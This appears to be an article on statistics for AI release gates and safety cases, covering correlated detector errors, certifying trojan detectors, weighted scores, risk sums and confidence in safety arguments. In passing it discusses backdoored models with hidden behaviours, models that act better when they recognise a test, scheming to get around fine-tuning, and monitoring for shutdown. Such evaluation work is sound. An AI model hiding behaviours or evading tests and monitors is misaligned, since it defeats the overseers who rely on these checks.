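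None of these figures can serve as ρ in Pollanen's model, because they come from pools that mix good and bad models. The results of two tests that both detect bad models will be correlated across such a pool even if their errors are unrelated. With Pollanen's error rates and a pool that is half good and half bad, two tests with independent errors would have a pass-or-fail correlation of 0.45. To estimate ρ, a developer has to measure the correlation only among models already known to be bad. With one pair of tests, it would take about 80 such models to tell a correlation of 0.4 from one of 0.2.

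The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme to detect trojans, which are hidden malicious behaviours planted in AI models. The organisers trained the models and planted trojans in some of them, so they knew the right answers when research teams' detectors were tested. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives average correlations between detectors of 0.68 to 0.87 across nine rounds. These correlations were calculated over clean and trojaned models together, so they overstate how often the detectors erred together. Combinations of detectors beat the best single detector in all nine rounds on the models used to fit the combinations, but in only five rounds on new models. Reese and colleagues suspect that combining similar detectors can amplify their errors. In a separate analysis in the same report, combining detectors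 from several teams helped.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. The models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A majority vote of the nine was right 72 percent of the time, about the same as the best single model. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time.

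Kohli estimates that the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, using the same effective-sample-size formula as for clustered questions. This estimate is a useful warning but is not enough to design a gate. Pollanen notes that correlation changes q and σ by different amounts, so one effective number of tests generally cannot give the correct value of both.

The task was not a safety test, and the correlation is across items, not candidate models, but it still suggests that high values of ρ are realistic. In a one-factor model with error rates of about a third, a correlation of 0.39 between right-or-wrong results implies a latent correlation of about 0.6, higher than any value in Pollanen's tables. Using more accurate judges may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models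 that share a developer or a base architecture.

### Certifying a gate with labelled candidates

Pollanen also describes a way to guarantee a gate's precision without knowing ρ or assuming a latent factor. The team first fixes the tests, their thresholds and a shortlist of J possible gates. It then runs the tests on a separate sample of candidates already known to be good or bad. For each gate, it calculates an exact upper confidence bound on q and an exact lower confidence bound on σ. Putting both into the precision formula gives a lower bound on precision.

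For 95 percent confidence overall, the Bonferroni correction gives each of the 2J bounds an error rate of 0.05/(2J), so the team can look at all the results before choosing a gate. The team then picks the most lenient gate whose certified precision meets the target.

Suppose the shortlist has 20 gates, the target is 99 percent precision, there are 100 bad candidates per good one, and the team has already shown that the gate keeps at least 30 percent of good candidates. The upper bound on q then has to be below 0.3 × 0.01/(0.99 × 100), or about 3 in 100,000, with an error rate of 0.00125. Showing this takes about 221,000 known-bad candidates, all of which must fail the gate. If the gate keeps only 9.7 percent of good candidates, as in the case with 5,182 tests, it takes about 682,000. Each candidate is a whole AI model that has to go through every test, whereas the 299 cases needed for a single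 criterion are answers from one model.

Considering one gate instead of 20 would reduce the 221,000 only to about 122,000. Lowering the precision target to 90 percent would reduce it to about 20,000. A better pool would reduce it the most, to about 2,200 if good and bad candidates were equally common.

Existing collections of known-bad models are far smaller. The image-recognition rounds of the IARPA programme used about 1,000 models each, half of them with trojans. If none of 500 bad models passed a gate, the 95 percent upper bound on q would be 0.6 percent. For a gate that passes 30 percent of good candidates, this bound guarantees a precision of 98 percent if good and bad candidates are equally common, but only 33 percent if there are 100 bad candidates for every good one. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering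 users or secretly favouring a country. If none of the 56 passed the same gate, the guaranteed precision would be only about 5 percent with 100 bad candidates for every good one.

The labelled candidates also have to be independent and similar to the ones the gate will be used on. Checkpoints from one training run aren't independent, and a flaw that researchers planted on purpose may be easier or harder to detect than one that arises by accident. Real releases provide more realistic labels, but there are very few of them, and Williams and colleagues had only four to study.

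## Weighted scores and summed risks

A partial-pass rule counts only passes, so it treats a narrow miss and a complete failure alike. A developer can use more information by combining the results into one number and comparing it with a threshold. That number can be a weighted score, which averages the results on different criteria, or a risk sum, which adds up the harm expected from different hazards.

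### A good total with a failed criterion

Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI, used a weighted score to rank entries in a weld-inspection challenge. Each entry was an AI component that labelled the weld in an image as good, defective or unknown. Under the *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, the organisers scored six attributes on a common scale and took a weighted mean. They set the scale so that a good entry, with about 3 percent errors, scored around 90 out of 100.

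Suppose a factory sets a pass mark of 90 for release. The table shows the real weights, the scores of an invented entry, and the lowest score on each attribute with which an entry could still pass if its other five scores were perfect.

| Attribute | What it measures | Weight | Invented entry | Lowest score that can still total 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Accuracy, cost of errors and speed | 0.30 | 96 | 67 |
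| Uncertainty | Whether stated probabilities match real error rates | 0.15 | 94 | 33 |
| Robustness | Accuracy on blurred, darkened, rotated or shifted images | 0.25 | 95 | 60 |
| Monitoring | Recognising images too poor to judge | 0.20 | 95 | 50 |
| Generalisation | Accuracy on kinds of weld absent from training | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Drift | Coping with gradual changes in the images | 0.05 | 95 | 0 |

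The invented entry is useless on new kinds of weld, but its total is 90.4. If working on new welds is a mandatory criterion, the factory should hold this component, but the factory's gate releases it. More test images would only make the factory surer that the total is above 90. The factory would have to raise the pass mark to 99 for the total alone to guarantee a generalisation score of at least 80.

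A weighted total can also shrink a severe penalty. The organisers set a penalty of 3,000 points for a missed defect and 30 for a false alarm. But the summed penalties enter the performance score through a term that can only range from 0 to 1 and makes up 40 percent of that score, which makes up 30 percent of the total. Before rescaling, an entry can therefore lose at most 12 points out of 100 through this term. The organisers did check that an entry that calls every weld good gets a very low total. This happens because a fault that large lowers several attributes at once, so a fault confined to one attribute is easier to miss.

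In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, an earlier paper from the same programme, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) call the weighted sum the most widely used way to combine criteria. They say its major limitation is that it assumes criteria do not interact, so a gain on one counts the same whatever the scores on the others. They suggest the Choquet integral, which assigns a weight to every group of criteria as well as to each criterion alone.

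For example, suppose accuracy and robustness have a weight of 0.2 each on their own and 1 together, and a system scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.3 on robustness. Both scores reach 0.3, so that part counts in full. Only accuracy covers the remaining 0.6, so that part is multiplied by 0.2. The result is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.42, compared with a plain average of 0.6. If neither criterion has any weight on its own, the result is the lower score, 0.3, and a strong result cannot offset a weak one.

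### The margin of error of a weighted score

A total has sampling error too. If the scores are X₁ to X_K, with weights w₁ to w_K, the variance of the weighted sum is

Var(Σ w_k X_k) = Σ w_k² Var(X_k) + 2 Σ w_j w_k Cov(X_j, X_k),

where the last sum covers each pair of criteria once. The covariance of two scores is their correlation multiplied by both standard errors. It is positive if the scores tend to be too high or too low together, and negative if their errors tend to cancel.

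Scores from the same test cases usually have correlated errors. In the welding challenge, the performance and uncertainty scores use the same set of images, and the robustness score uses altered copies of some of them. If each of the six scores had a standard error of 2 points and the errors were independent, the 95 percent interval for the total would be plus or minus 1.8 points. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would be plus or minus 3.1 points.

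Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, measured the effect for a score that combines accuracy, explainability and robustness. They used a paired bootstrap to see how the components vary together. They drew 2,000 new samples from the test cases, with repeats allowed, and recomputed every component on each sample.

The first example is a simulated AI agent that has to pass two checks, one before it acts and one afterwards. The scores on the checks were 0.937 and 0.862, and the composite is their product, 0.808. The variance formula holds approximately for a product if each weight is replaced by the composite's rate of change in that component. The errors of the two checks had a correlation of 0.31. The 95 percent interval was 0.768 to 0.847, but assuming independence gave 0.773 to 0.843, an interval 11 percent too narrow. In the second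 example, two credit-scoring models were tested on the same 300 loan records. The correlation was 0.71, the composite was 0.827, and the interval assuming independence was 23.6 percent too narrow.

Assuming independence can also make the interval too wide. Sokolov and colleagues computed eight further composites from the credit data, using two models and four ways of averaging. The assumption made the interval too wide in seven of them, by up to 3.1 percent, and too narrow in one. The direction of the error depended partly on how they tested robustness. The robustness and explainability scores were negatively correlated when they swapped the highest and lowest values of each input, but positively correlated when they added random noise instead. A developer therefore cannot tell whether assuming independence is cautious or reckless without measuring the correlation.

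In simulations where the true composite was known, the paired intervals contained it in 94.1 to 97.1 percent of trials, close to the intended 95 percent. Intervals that assumed independence contained it in 80.2 to 99.8 percent.

Under Sokolov and colleagues' rule, a system passes if the whole interval is above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise undecided. With a threshold of 0.77, the simulated agent would pass using the interval that assumes independence but be undecided using the correct one. For most thresholds, the two intervals would give the same verdict.

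A developer who wants to stop strong results from offsetting weak ones could use the lowest component score as the composite. But the interval for that score is unreliable when two components are nearly tied for lowest. In one such case, two standard methods gave intervals that differed in width by 27 percent. For near-ties, Sokolov and colleagues recommend looking at the component intervals, which amounts to testing each criterion separately, as an all-must-pass rule does.

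### Adding expected harms

Risk sums have a longer history in the nuclear industry. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a reactor accident into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined them. For AI misuse, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected yearly harm from each type of cyberattack as

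attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success,

and add the results. Expected values can be added even when the hazards are correlated, but the hazards must not overlap. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that criminals may use stolen passwords in a later ransomware attack, and that their sum does not represent such links.

The definition of a risk has to include the period and the number of users. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the probability of harm may be tiny for one interaction with an AI system but high across all interactions in a year. If one response in 10 million is harmful, a system that gives a billion responses a year will give about 100 harmful ones.

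The same paper notes that a regulator can deliberately be cautious by using the upper confidence bound on a harm's probability. This is reasonable for one hazard, but the caution accumulates when the regulator adds the bounds for many. If ten estimates have independent normal errors of equal size, the sum of their upper bounds has ten times the safety margin of a single estimate. An upper bound on the sum at the same confidence level needs only √10, or about 3.2, times the single-estimate margin.

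### Ten clean tests and one summed rate

The difference is even larger for the assistant with ten criteria. Suppose the developer wants to limit the summed rate S = p₁ + … + p₁₀, the average number of failures of any kind per response. The chance that a response contains at least one failure is at most S. The assistant has no failures in 299 cases on each criterion, so each rate has a 95 percent upper bound of about 1 percent. Adding the ten bounds gives about 10 percent.

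The same results support a bound of about 1 percent on the whole sum. If the ten samples are independent, the probability that all of them are clean is

(1 − p₁)^299 × … × (1 − p₁₀)^299 ≤ (1 − S/10)^2990.

The inequality holds because, for a given sum, the product is largest when the ten rates are equal. The right-hand side is 5 percent when S is 1.001 percent, and smaller for larger S. An assistant with a summed rate above 1.001 percent therefore has less than a 5 percent chance of producing ten clean tests. A summed rate of 1 percent would produce about three failures on average across the ten tests, however the rate is divided among the criteria.

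The samples have to be independent of each other, and so do the prompts within each sample. If the developer uses one set of 299 prompts for all ten criteria, finding no failures still limits the share of prompts that cause any failure to about 1 percent. But each of those prompts might cause all ten failures, so a 1 percent share could mean a summed rate of 10 percent. Unless the developer knows how failures overlap, it can claim only the 10 percent bound.

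As with a single criterion, the developer has to fix the procedure in advance, including what to claim if failures occur. With independent samples of equal size, the developer can base the bound on the total number of failures. One failure across all ten tests gives a bound of about 1.6 percent on the sum, and three give about 2.6 percent. A developer who looks at the results and then drops a criterion with failures from the sum no longer has 95 percent confidence.

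When the failures differ in severity, the most harmful kind determines most of the bound. Suppose a privacy leak costs $1,000 and each of the other nine kinds of failure costs $10. Ten clean tests of 299 cases each then limit the expected cost to about $10 per response, nearly all of it from possible leaks. If the developer expands the leak test to 2,990 cases, all clean, and leaves the other tests unchanged, the bound falls to about $1.

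### A risk model that simulates its uncertainty

For most catastrophic hazards, developers can't count failures in a test and have to rely on expert estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They estimated the yearly damage from each kind by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

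Nine human specialists gave a best estimate and a confidence interval for each factor in one scenario, at different levels of AI ability. Language models playing experts did the same for the other scenarios. Murray and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each answer and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every factor and multiplies the values together. The spread of the products shows how uncertain the yearly damage is.

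All four factors contributed similarly to the spread, and fixing any one of them left much of the uncertainty in place. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. The spread also grew with AI ability in nearly every scenario.

Multiplying uncertain factors makes the uncertainty grow quickly. If four factors are each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, and their errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the product is uncertain by a factor of nine. If the four errors always go in the same direction, the product is uncertain by a factor of 81. Jackson and colleagues warn that simpler risk models often treat such quantities as independent or nearly so.

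The average also depends heavily on the extremes. In two of Murray and colleagues' scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. They attribute this partly to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the no-AI baseline and so left out the rare, very large losses that had raised the baseline average. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

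A newer model of a single hazard has similarly wide results. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, simulated the damage from self-spreading malware if AI helped moderately skilled hackers write the most powerful kind of exploit. The 90 percent intervals covered one to two orders of magnitude. The experts and forecasters they surveyed disagreed most about how willing states would be to launch such an attack and how capable mid-level attackers are. Many plausible damage thresholds would fall inside an interval that wide, and the verdict for those thresholds would be undecided.

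### One total or separate limits

A total can catch an accumulation of small risks that separate limits miss. Ten failure rates of 0.9 percent each meet a limit of 1 percent, but they add up to 9 percent. Cybercrime similarly does most of its harm through many small incidents, according to *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026). The paper estimates the current damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. An AI-driven increase of 0.2 percent would add $1 billion a year, but crime data are too poor for anyone to detect such a change directly, so a developer could not easily check afterwards whether its total had been right.

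A total can also improve while one of the hazards in it gets worse. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime damage, about 73 percent of it from phishing and other common attacks. If better defences halved that part while the damage from skilled attackers doubled, the total would fall to about $61 billion. A developer watching only the total would miss the increase in damage from the attacks most likely to cause a catastrophe.

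The inputs to this estimate are illustrative, and Anterola and colleagues used single values where Murray and colleagues used distributions. The total is proportional to the $500 billion baseline, and uncertainty in that input alone could put the total anywhere from $14 billion to $136 billion. Anterola and colleagues compare their total with the $1 billion figure in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, but warn that the law's figure is for a single incident, while their total covers a year of mostly small incidents.

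The sum also leaves out any hazard that nobody has listed. Jackson and colleagues argue that this omission matters more for general-purpose AI than for a reactor, whose possible failures engineers can specify in advance. Waymo, the driverless-car company, does not think a complete numerical total is achievable yet.

The developer should therefore apply a separate limit to each mandatory criterion before considering a total. A total is more useful for comparing systems that meet all of these limits, or as an additional limit when the harms share a unit and their sum matters. The developer can add the limit on the sum as an eleventh criterion, and by Berger's theorem the false release rate stays at 5 percent.

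The extra criterion needs no new test cases, but a strict limit will block some good systems. With independent tests of 773 cases per criterion, a limit of 3 percent on the summed failure rate allows 15 failures across all criteria. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent on each criterion would meet that limit about 99 percent of the time. A limit of 2 percent allows only eight failures, and the same assistant would meet it about 63 percent of the time.

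## Confidence carried through a safety argument

A limit on summed risk, like every gate described so far, relies on assumptions that the tests do not measure. Ten clean tests establish little if the grader misses failures, if users ask different questions from the testers, or if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. A *safety case* presents these assumptions alongside the test results, in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the approach to the 1970s, when a British committee found that detailed safety rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking. Oil, rail and defence companies now use safety cases.

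In safety arguments, *confidence* means the posterior probability an assessor assigns to a claim, not a confidence level.

Doubt about the argument adds to the risk of releasing the system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give the formula

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong),

where P is the confidence in the argument. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious accident is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is right and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. At 95 percent confidence, the overall risk is about 6 in 10,000, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

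More testing cannot remove doubt about an assumption behind the test. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) considers safety software that handles 4,603 test demands without a failure. This gives 99 percent confidence that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands, if the test resembles real use. If the assessor is only 99 percent sure of that assumption and, to be cautious, treats the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, doubt about the claim rises from 1 percent to 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01, or 1.99 percent.

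For the assistant, 299 clean cases and a flat prior leave about 5 percent doubt that the failure rate is below 1 percent. If the developer is only 90 percent sure that the grader and the prompts are sound, the doubt could be as high as 14 percent. Even with 3,000 clean cases, the doubt could be 10 percent.

### Multiplying confidences and adding doubts

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI, sets out a method for building and checking safety cases. The argument is a tree in which a top claim, such as "this system is safe to deploy", depends on subclaims, and the lowest subclaims depend on evidence. A step may also need a *side-claim*, which states a condition the step relies on, such as that the test conditions match real ones.

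Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound and search for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim, a step or a piece of evidence might be wrong. They have to answer each defeater, change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining doubt is negligible. Only then do they calculate confidence. Assurance 2.0 originally offered two ways of doing this for a claim that needs n subclaims and side-claims, with confidences c₁ to cₙ:

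- The product method multiplies them: c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.
- The sum of doubts subtracts every doubt from one: 1 − [(1 − c₁) + … + (1 − cₙ)]. A negative result counts as zero.

If the n claims are independent, the product of their confidences is the probability that all of them are true. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives a minimum for that probability however the claims are related, by the same inequality as the Bonferroni correction.

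### A seven-day limit on shutting down an AI system

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so the argument relies on spotting new ones after release. The part they analysed is the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. They chose the confidence values purely for illustration.

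| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in its side-claim | Product | Sum of the two doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Staff update the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.2 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.5 |

One more side-claim, that the three activities follow each other without delay, has a confidence of 0.8. The product of all seven confidences is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a confidence of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which counts as zero.

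The sum of doubts is exact when the doubts are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two of the claims can be false together. Barrett and colleagues say that it is exact when the doubts are independent, but two independent doubts of 10 percent each give a 19 percent chance that at least one claim is false, not 20 percent.

A result of zero therefore means only that the seven numbers alone are not enough to guarantee any confidence in the seven-day claim, which may still be true. Depending on how the claims are related, the probability that all seven are true could be anywhere from zero to 0.6, the lowest of the seven. The seven-day claim could also be true when a subclaim is false. If detection took two days, the update three and the shutdown one, the developer would miss the one-day limit on detection but finish in six days.

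Barrett and colleagues then asked how much confidence each of the seven components would need for 95 percent overall, if all seven were equal. The sum of doubts, which uses the same arithmetic as the Bonferroni correction, allows each component a doubt of 0.05/7, or 0.71 percent, so each needs 99.29 percent confidence. The product method, which uses the same arithmetic as the Šidák correction, requires each confidence to be the seventh root of 0.95, or 99.27 percent.

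Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3 percent to be extremely hard to reach for any of these claims, and a complete safety case has many more components.

The figures may still help a developer decide what to work on. One defeater is that earlier attacks went undetected for weeks. If answering it raised the first number from 0.6 to 0.85, the product would rise from 0.17 to 0.25. Another is that managers under pressure might keep the system online. On Barrett and colleagues' assumptions, answering that one would raise the product only to 0.20.

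### Language models as a panel of experts

To get the input probabilities, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Their panel was 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

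As a test, the panel first answered 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers became known after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities matched the actual frequencies better than the website's own forecasts did. The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters of the cyber argument was to hold up. It gave seven of them between 62 and 73 percent, and gave 19 percent to the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning. Over ten repeated runs, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points.

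Repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and nobody yet knows the right answers about these defeaters. Copies of one model are also likely to share errors. Kohli's nine different models provided only about as much information as two independent judges, and 50 copies of the same model could easily provide less. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding human experts to the panel.

### Objections and replies

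Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA, examined 12 published methods of calculating confidence in safety arguments and found counterexamples to nine. In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards and the evidence about one of them is very bad. The method still accepts the argument, giving the overall safety claim a support of 0.77 out of 1, compared with 0.80 when the evidence about that hazard is good. If the analyst relabels 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, support falls to 0.08 and the method rejects the argument, although neither the system nor the evidence has changed.

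Another method is barely sensitive to doubt about whether the list of hazards is complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9 percent to 0.1 percent, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90 to 86 percent.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors using Assurance 2.0 check the logic first, so they would reject an argument with such a weak subclaim before calculating anything. The method also multiplies confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in a side-claim. If the completeness of the hazard list is a side-claim and the rest of the argument gives 90 percent, lowering confidence in the list to 0.1 percent would lower the result to 0.09 percent.

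This answers the extreme examples but not Graydon and Holloway's more basic objection, that no one has shown these numbers to be trustworthy enough for release decisions. They call for studies of whether different assessors get similar results, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby report no such study and recommend the numbers only as a supplement to checking the logic and looking for defeaters.

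In both original calculations, a developer can also raise the result by leaving assumptions out, because every stated assumption with any doubt lowers it. Without its four side-claims, the seven-day argument would score 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43 instead of 0.17. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the figure for a more carefully justified argument, but Barrett and colleagues point out that these adjustments are subjective.

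Practitioners are also sceptical of numerical methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 viewed these methods negatively and one positively. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) proposes a system in which assessors express confidence in deliberately vague terms instead of exact numbers.

### Matching the calculation to the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either original method for general use, because both give very low results and largely ignore why an argument has several subclaims. They now choose a calculation for each step of the argument. The table applies several of these calculations to subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

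| How the subclaims support the main claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and their relationship is unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each covers a separate, equally important share of the possible problems | Average | 0.85 |
| All address the same problems and overlap completely | Highest confidence | 0.90 |
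| All address the same problems in independent ways | One minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The seven-day argument still requires multiplication because each step depends on the one before. Bloomfield and Rushby get 21.8 percent, but they leave out the side-claim about delays. Including that claim brings the figure back to 17 percent.

The average is the riskiest choice for a release gate. It suits cases where only one situation applies at a time, such as different operating conditions. But an assistant can fail several release criteria at once, for example by both inventing sources and leaking private data. If each of ten criteria has a 95 percent probability of being met, the average is 95 percent, but the probability that all ten are met may be far lower.

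Averaging can also bring back the problem with relabelled hazards. Two subclaims with 95 and 50 percent confidence average 72.5 percent. If an analyst splits the first into ten parts, each still at 95 percent, the average of the 11 subclaims rises to 90.9 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, since the confidence in each part should change after a split. A simpler remedy is to fix the weights by risk. If the ten parts together keep half the weight, the result stays at 72.5 percent.

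### When a second line of argument helps

Some safety cases support the same claim with two separate lines of argument, or "legs". The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station did this for the software in its main protection system. If each leg gives 90 percent confidence and the legs are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the combined confidence is 99 percent. Bloomfield and Littlewood think such independence is unlikely in practice. They cite research which found that physicists measuring constants such as the speed of light were overconfident for more than a century, even though they checked each other's work.

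The 99 percent figure also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. If two independent pieces of evidence would each raise a 50 percent belief to 90 percent, then by Bayes' theorem they raise it to 98.8 percent together. If the assessor was already at 90 percent and neither piece of evidence changed that, the belief stays at 90 percent.

A shared assumption limits how much confidence a second leg can add. Suppose both legs depend on the same definition of a harmful answer, and the developer is 95 percent sure that the definition is right. If each leg gives 90 percent confidence overall and the other doubts about each leg are independent, the two together give about 94.7 percent. Adding more legs that use the same definition cannot raise the total above 95 percent.

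Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled this problem for safety software. One leg of the argument is testing, and the other is a mathematical proof that the program matches its written specification. Testing needs an "oracle", a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and a mistake in the specification can make the oracle wrong too. In one plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt to a third of what it was with testing alone. Two fully independent legs could have cut it much further.

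Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which a successful proof lowered confidence. In their model, they cautiously assume that any program would pass a check against a faulty specification, so a successful proof makes a faulty specification more likely. That casts doubt on the oracle and on the clean test results. They take no position on whether this happens with real experts and real systems. A similar effect could occur in AI testing, where a suspiciously perfect score may indicate a broken grader.

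Bloomfield and Rushby treat doubt about independence more crudely. In their example, testing gives 95 percent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and analysing the code without running it gives 90 percent. If the two methods are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5 percent. If the assessor is only 90 percent sure that they are independent enough, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5 percent by 0.9 and get 89.5 percent, which is less than testing gives alone. This is too low, because the confidence would still be 95 percent even if the methods overlapped completely. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99 percent.

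### Weak evidence behind a high probability

Because a posterior probability depends on the prior, it can be high even when the evidence is weak. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, again with invented numbers, a program that passes its tests has a 99.5 percent probability of being correct. But an incorrect program would pass 33 percent of the time, so the test would have a false release rate of 33 percent if used as a release gate. The posterior is high mainly because the assessor was already about 98.5 percent sure before testing that the program was correct.

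Assurance 2.0 therefore also measures how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In this example, a correct program passes 98.5 percent of the time, about three times as often as an incorrect one, so a pass only triples the odds that the program is correct. Passing a single 299-case test multiplies the odds that the failure rate is 0.1 percent, rather than at least 1 percent, by about 15 or more.

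Researchers have applied this check to an argument from Google DeepMind that an AI model lacks the abilities it would need to scheme against its developers. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), they found that the model's results on stand-in tasks only weakly confirmed two of the stronger claims: that the model lacks stealth at the level of the best humans and that it lacks basic situational awareness, in the forms that matter for deployment. The paper adds that the argument defines neither term adequately. A newer safety case, for a company called RobotCorp, includes DeepMind's argument, but the paper describes that case as too immature for an overall assessment of confidence.

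## Testing many candidates and retesting after a fix

The error rates given so far apply to a gate that tests one version of a system once. In practice, developers test again after a failure, compare several versions and rerun old tests after each change. All three can raise the actual false release rate far above the stated one.

An assistant that is exactly at the 1 percent limit on one criterion and excellent on the other nine has about a 5 percent chance of passing a gate made of 299-case tests. If the developer runs the whole test up to ten times, with fresh prompts each time, and releases the assistant once it passes, the chance of release is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent.

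Testing ten versions once each and releasing one that passes also gives a 40 percent chance of a release, if all ten have failure rates at the limit and the tests are independent. The best score tends to understate that version's true failure rate. If ten versions each fail 2 percent of the time and each takes its own 300-case test, the lowest observed failure rate will average about 0.9 percent.

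A third problem arises when the developer tunes the system on the test set. Suppose an assistant fails two of 299 prompts, and the developer fixes those two failures and reruns the same 299 prompts. The assistant will almost certainly pass, even if its failure rate on other prompts has barely changed. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary corrections for the number of tests don't cover this case, because they assume the candidates don't depend on the test data.

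### Dividing the error allowance

When retesting on fresh cases or testing several versions, the developer can fix the number of attempts in advance and use a Bonferroni correction to divide the error allowance among them. With ten attempts, each has a false release limit of 0.5 percent and needs 528 clean cases per criterion. The allowance doesn't have to be divided among the criteria as well, because the assistant must pass all of them.

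Holm's 1979 procedure can approve more candidates with the same protection. It uses each candidate's p-value, which here is the probability of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly 1 percent. The developer sorts the m candidates by p-value and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on. The developer stops at the first candidate whose p-value exceeds its limit and approves only those before it. The table shows three versions tested on 600 cases each, with α at 5 percent.

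| Version | Failures | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.24% | 1.67% | 1.67% | Both |
| B | 1 | 1.70% | 1.67% | 2.5% | Holm only |
| C | 2 | 6.11% | 1.67% | 5% | Neither |

To see why this is safe, suppose b of the candidates are bad. When the procedure reaches the first bad one, at least b candidates remain, so the limit is at most α/b. The chance that any of the b bad candidates has a p-value that low is at most b × α/b = α.

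Holm's first comparison is the same as Bonferroni's, so Holm's method doesn't make a first acceptable version easier to find. It helps when several versions are acceptable and the developer wants to choose the cheapest or fastest.

A developer who can rank the candidates before testing may not need to divide the allowance. In fixed-sequence testing, each candidate gets the full 5 percent, but testing stops at the first one that fails. If the developer tests in the order A, B, C, it approves A and B. If it tests C first, it approves none of them, because C fails and testing stops.

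### Checking results before the test ends

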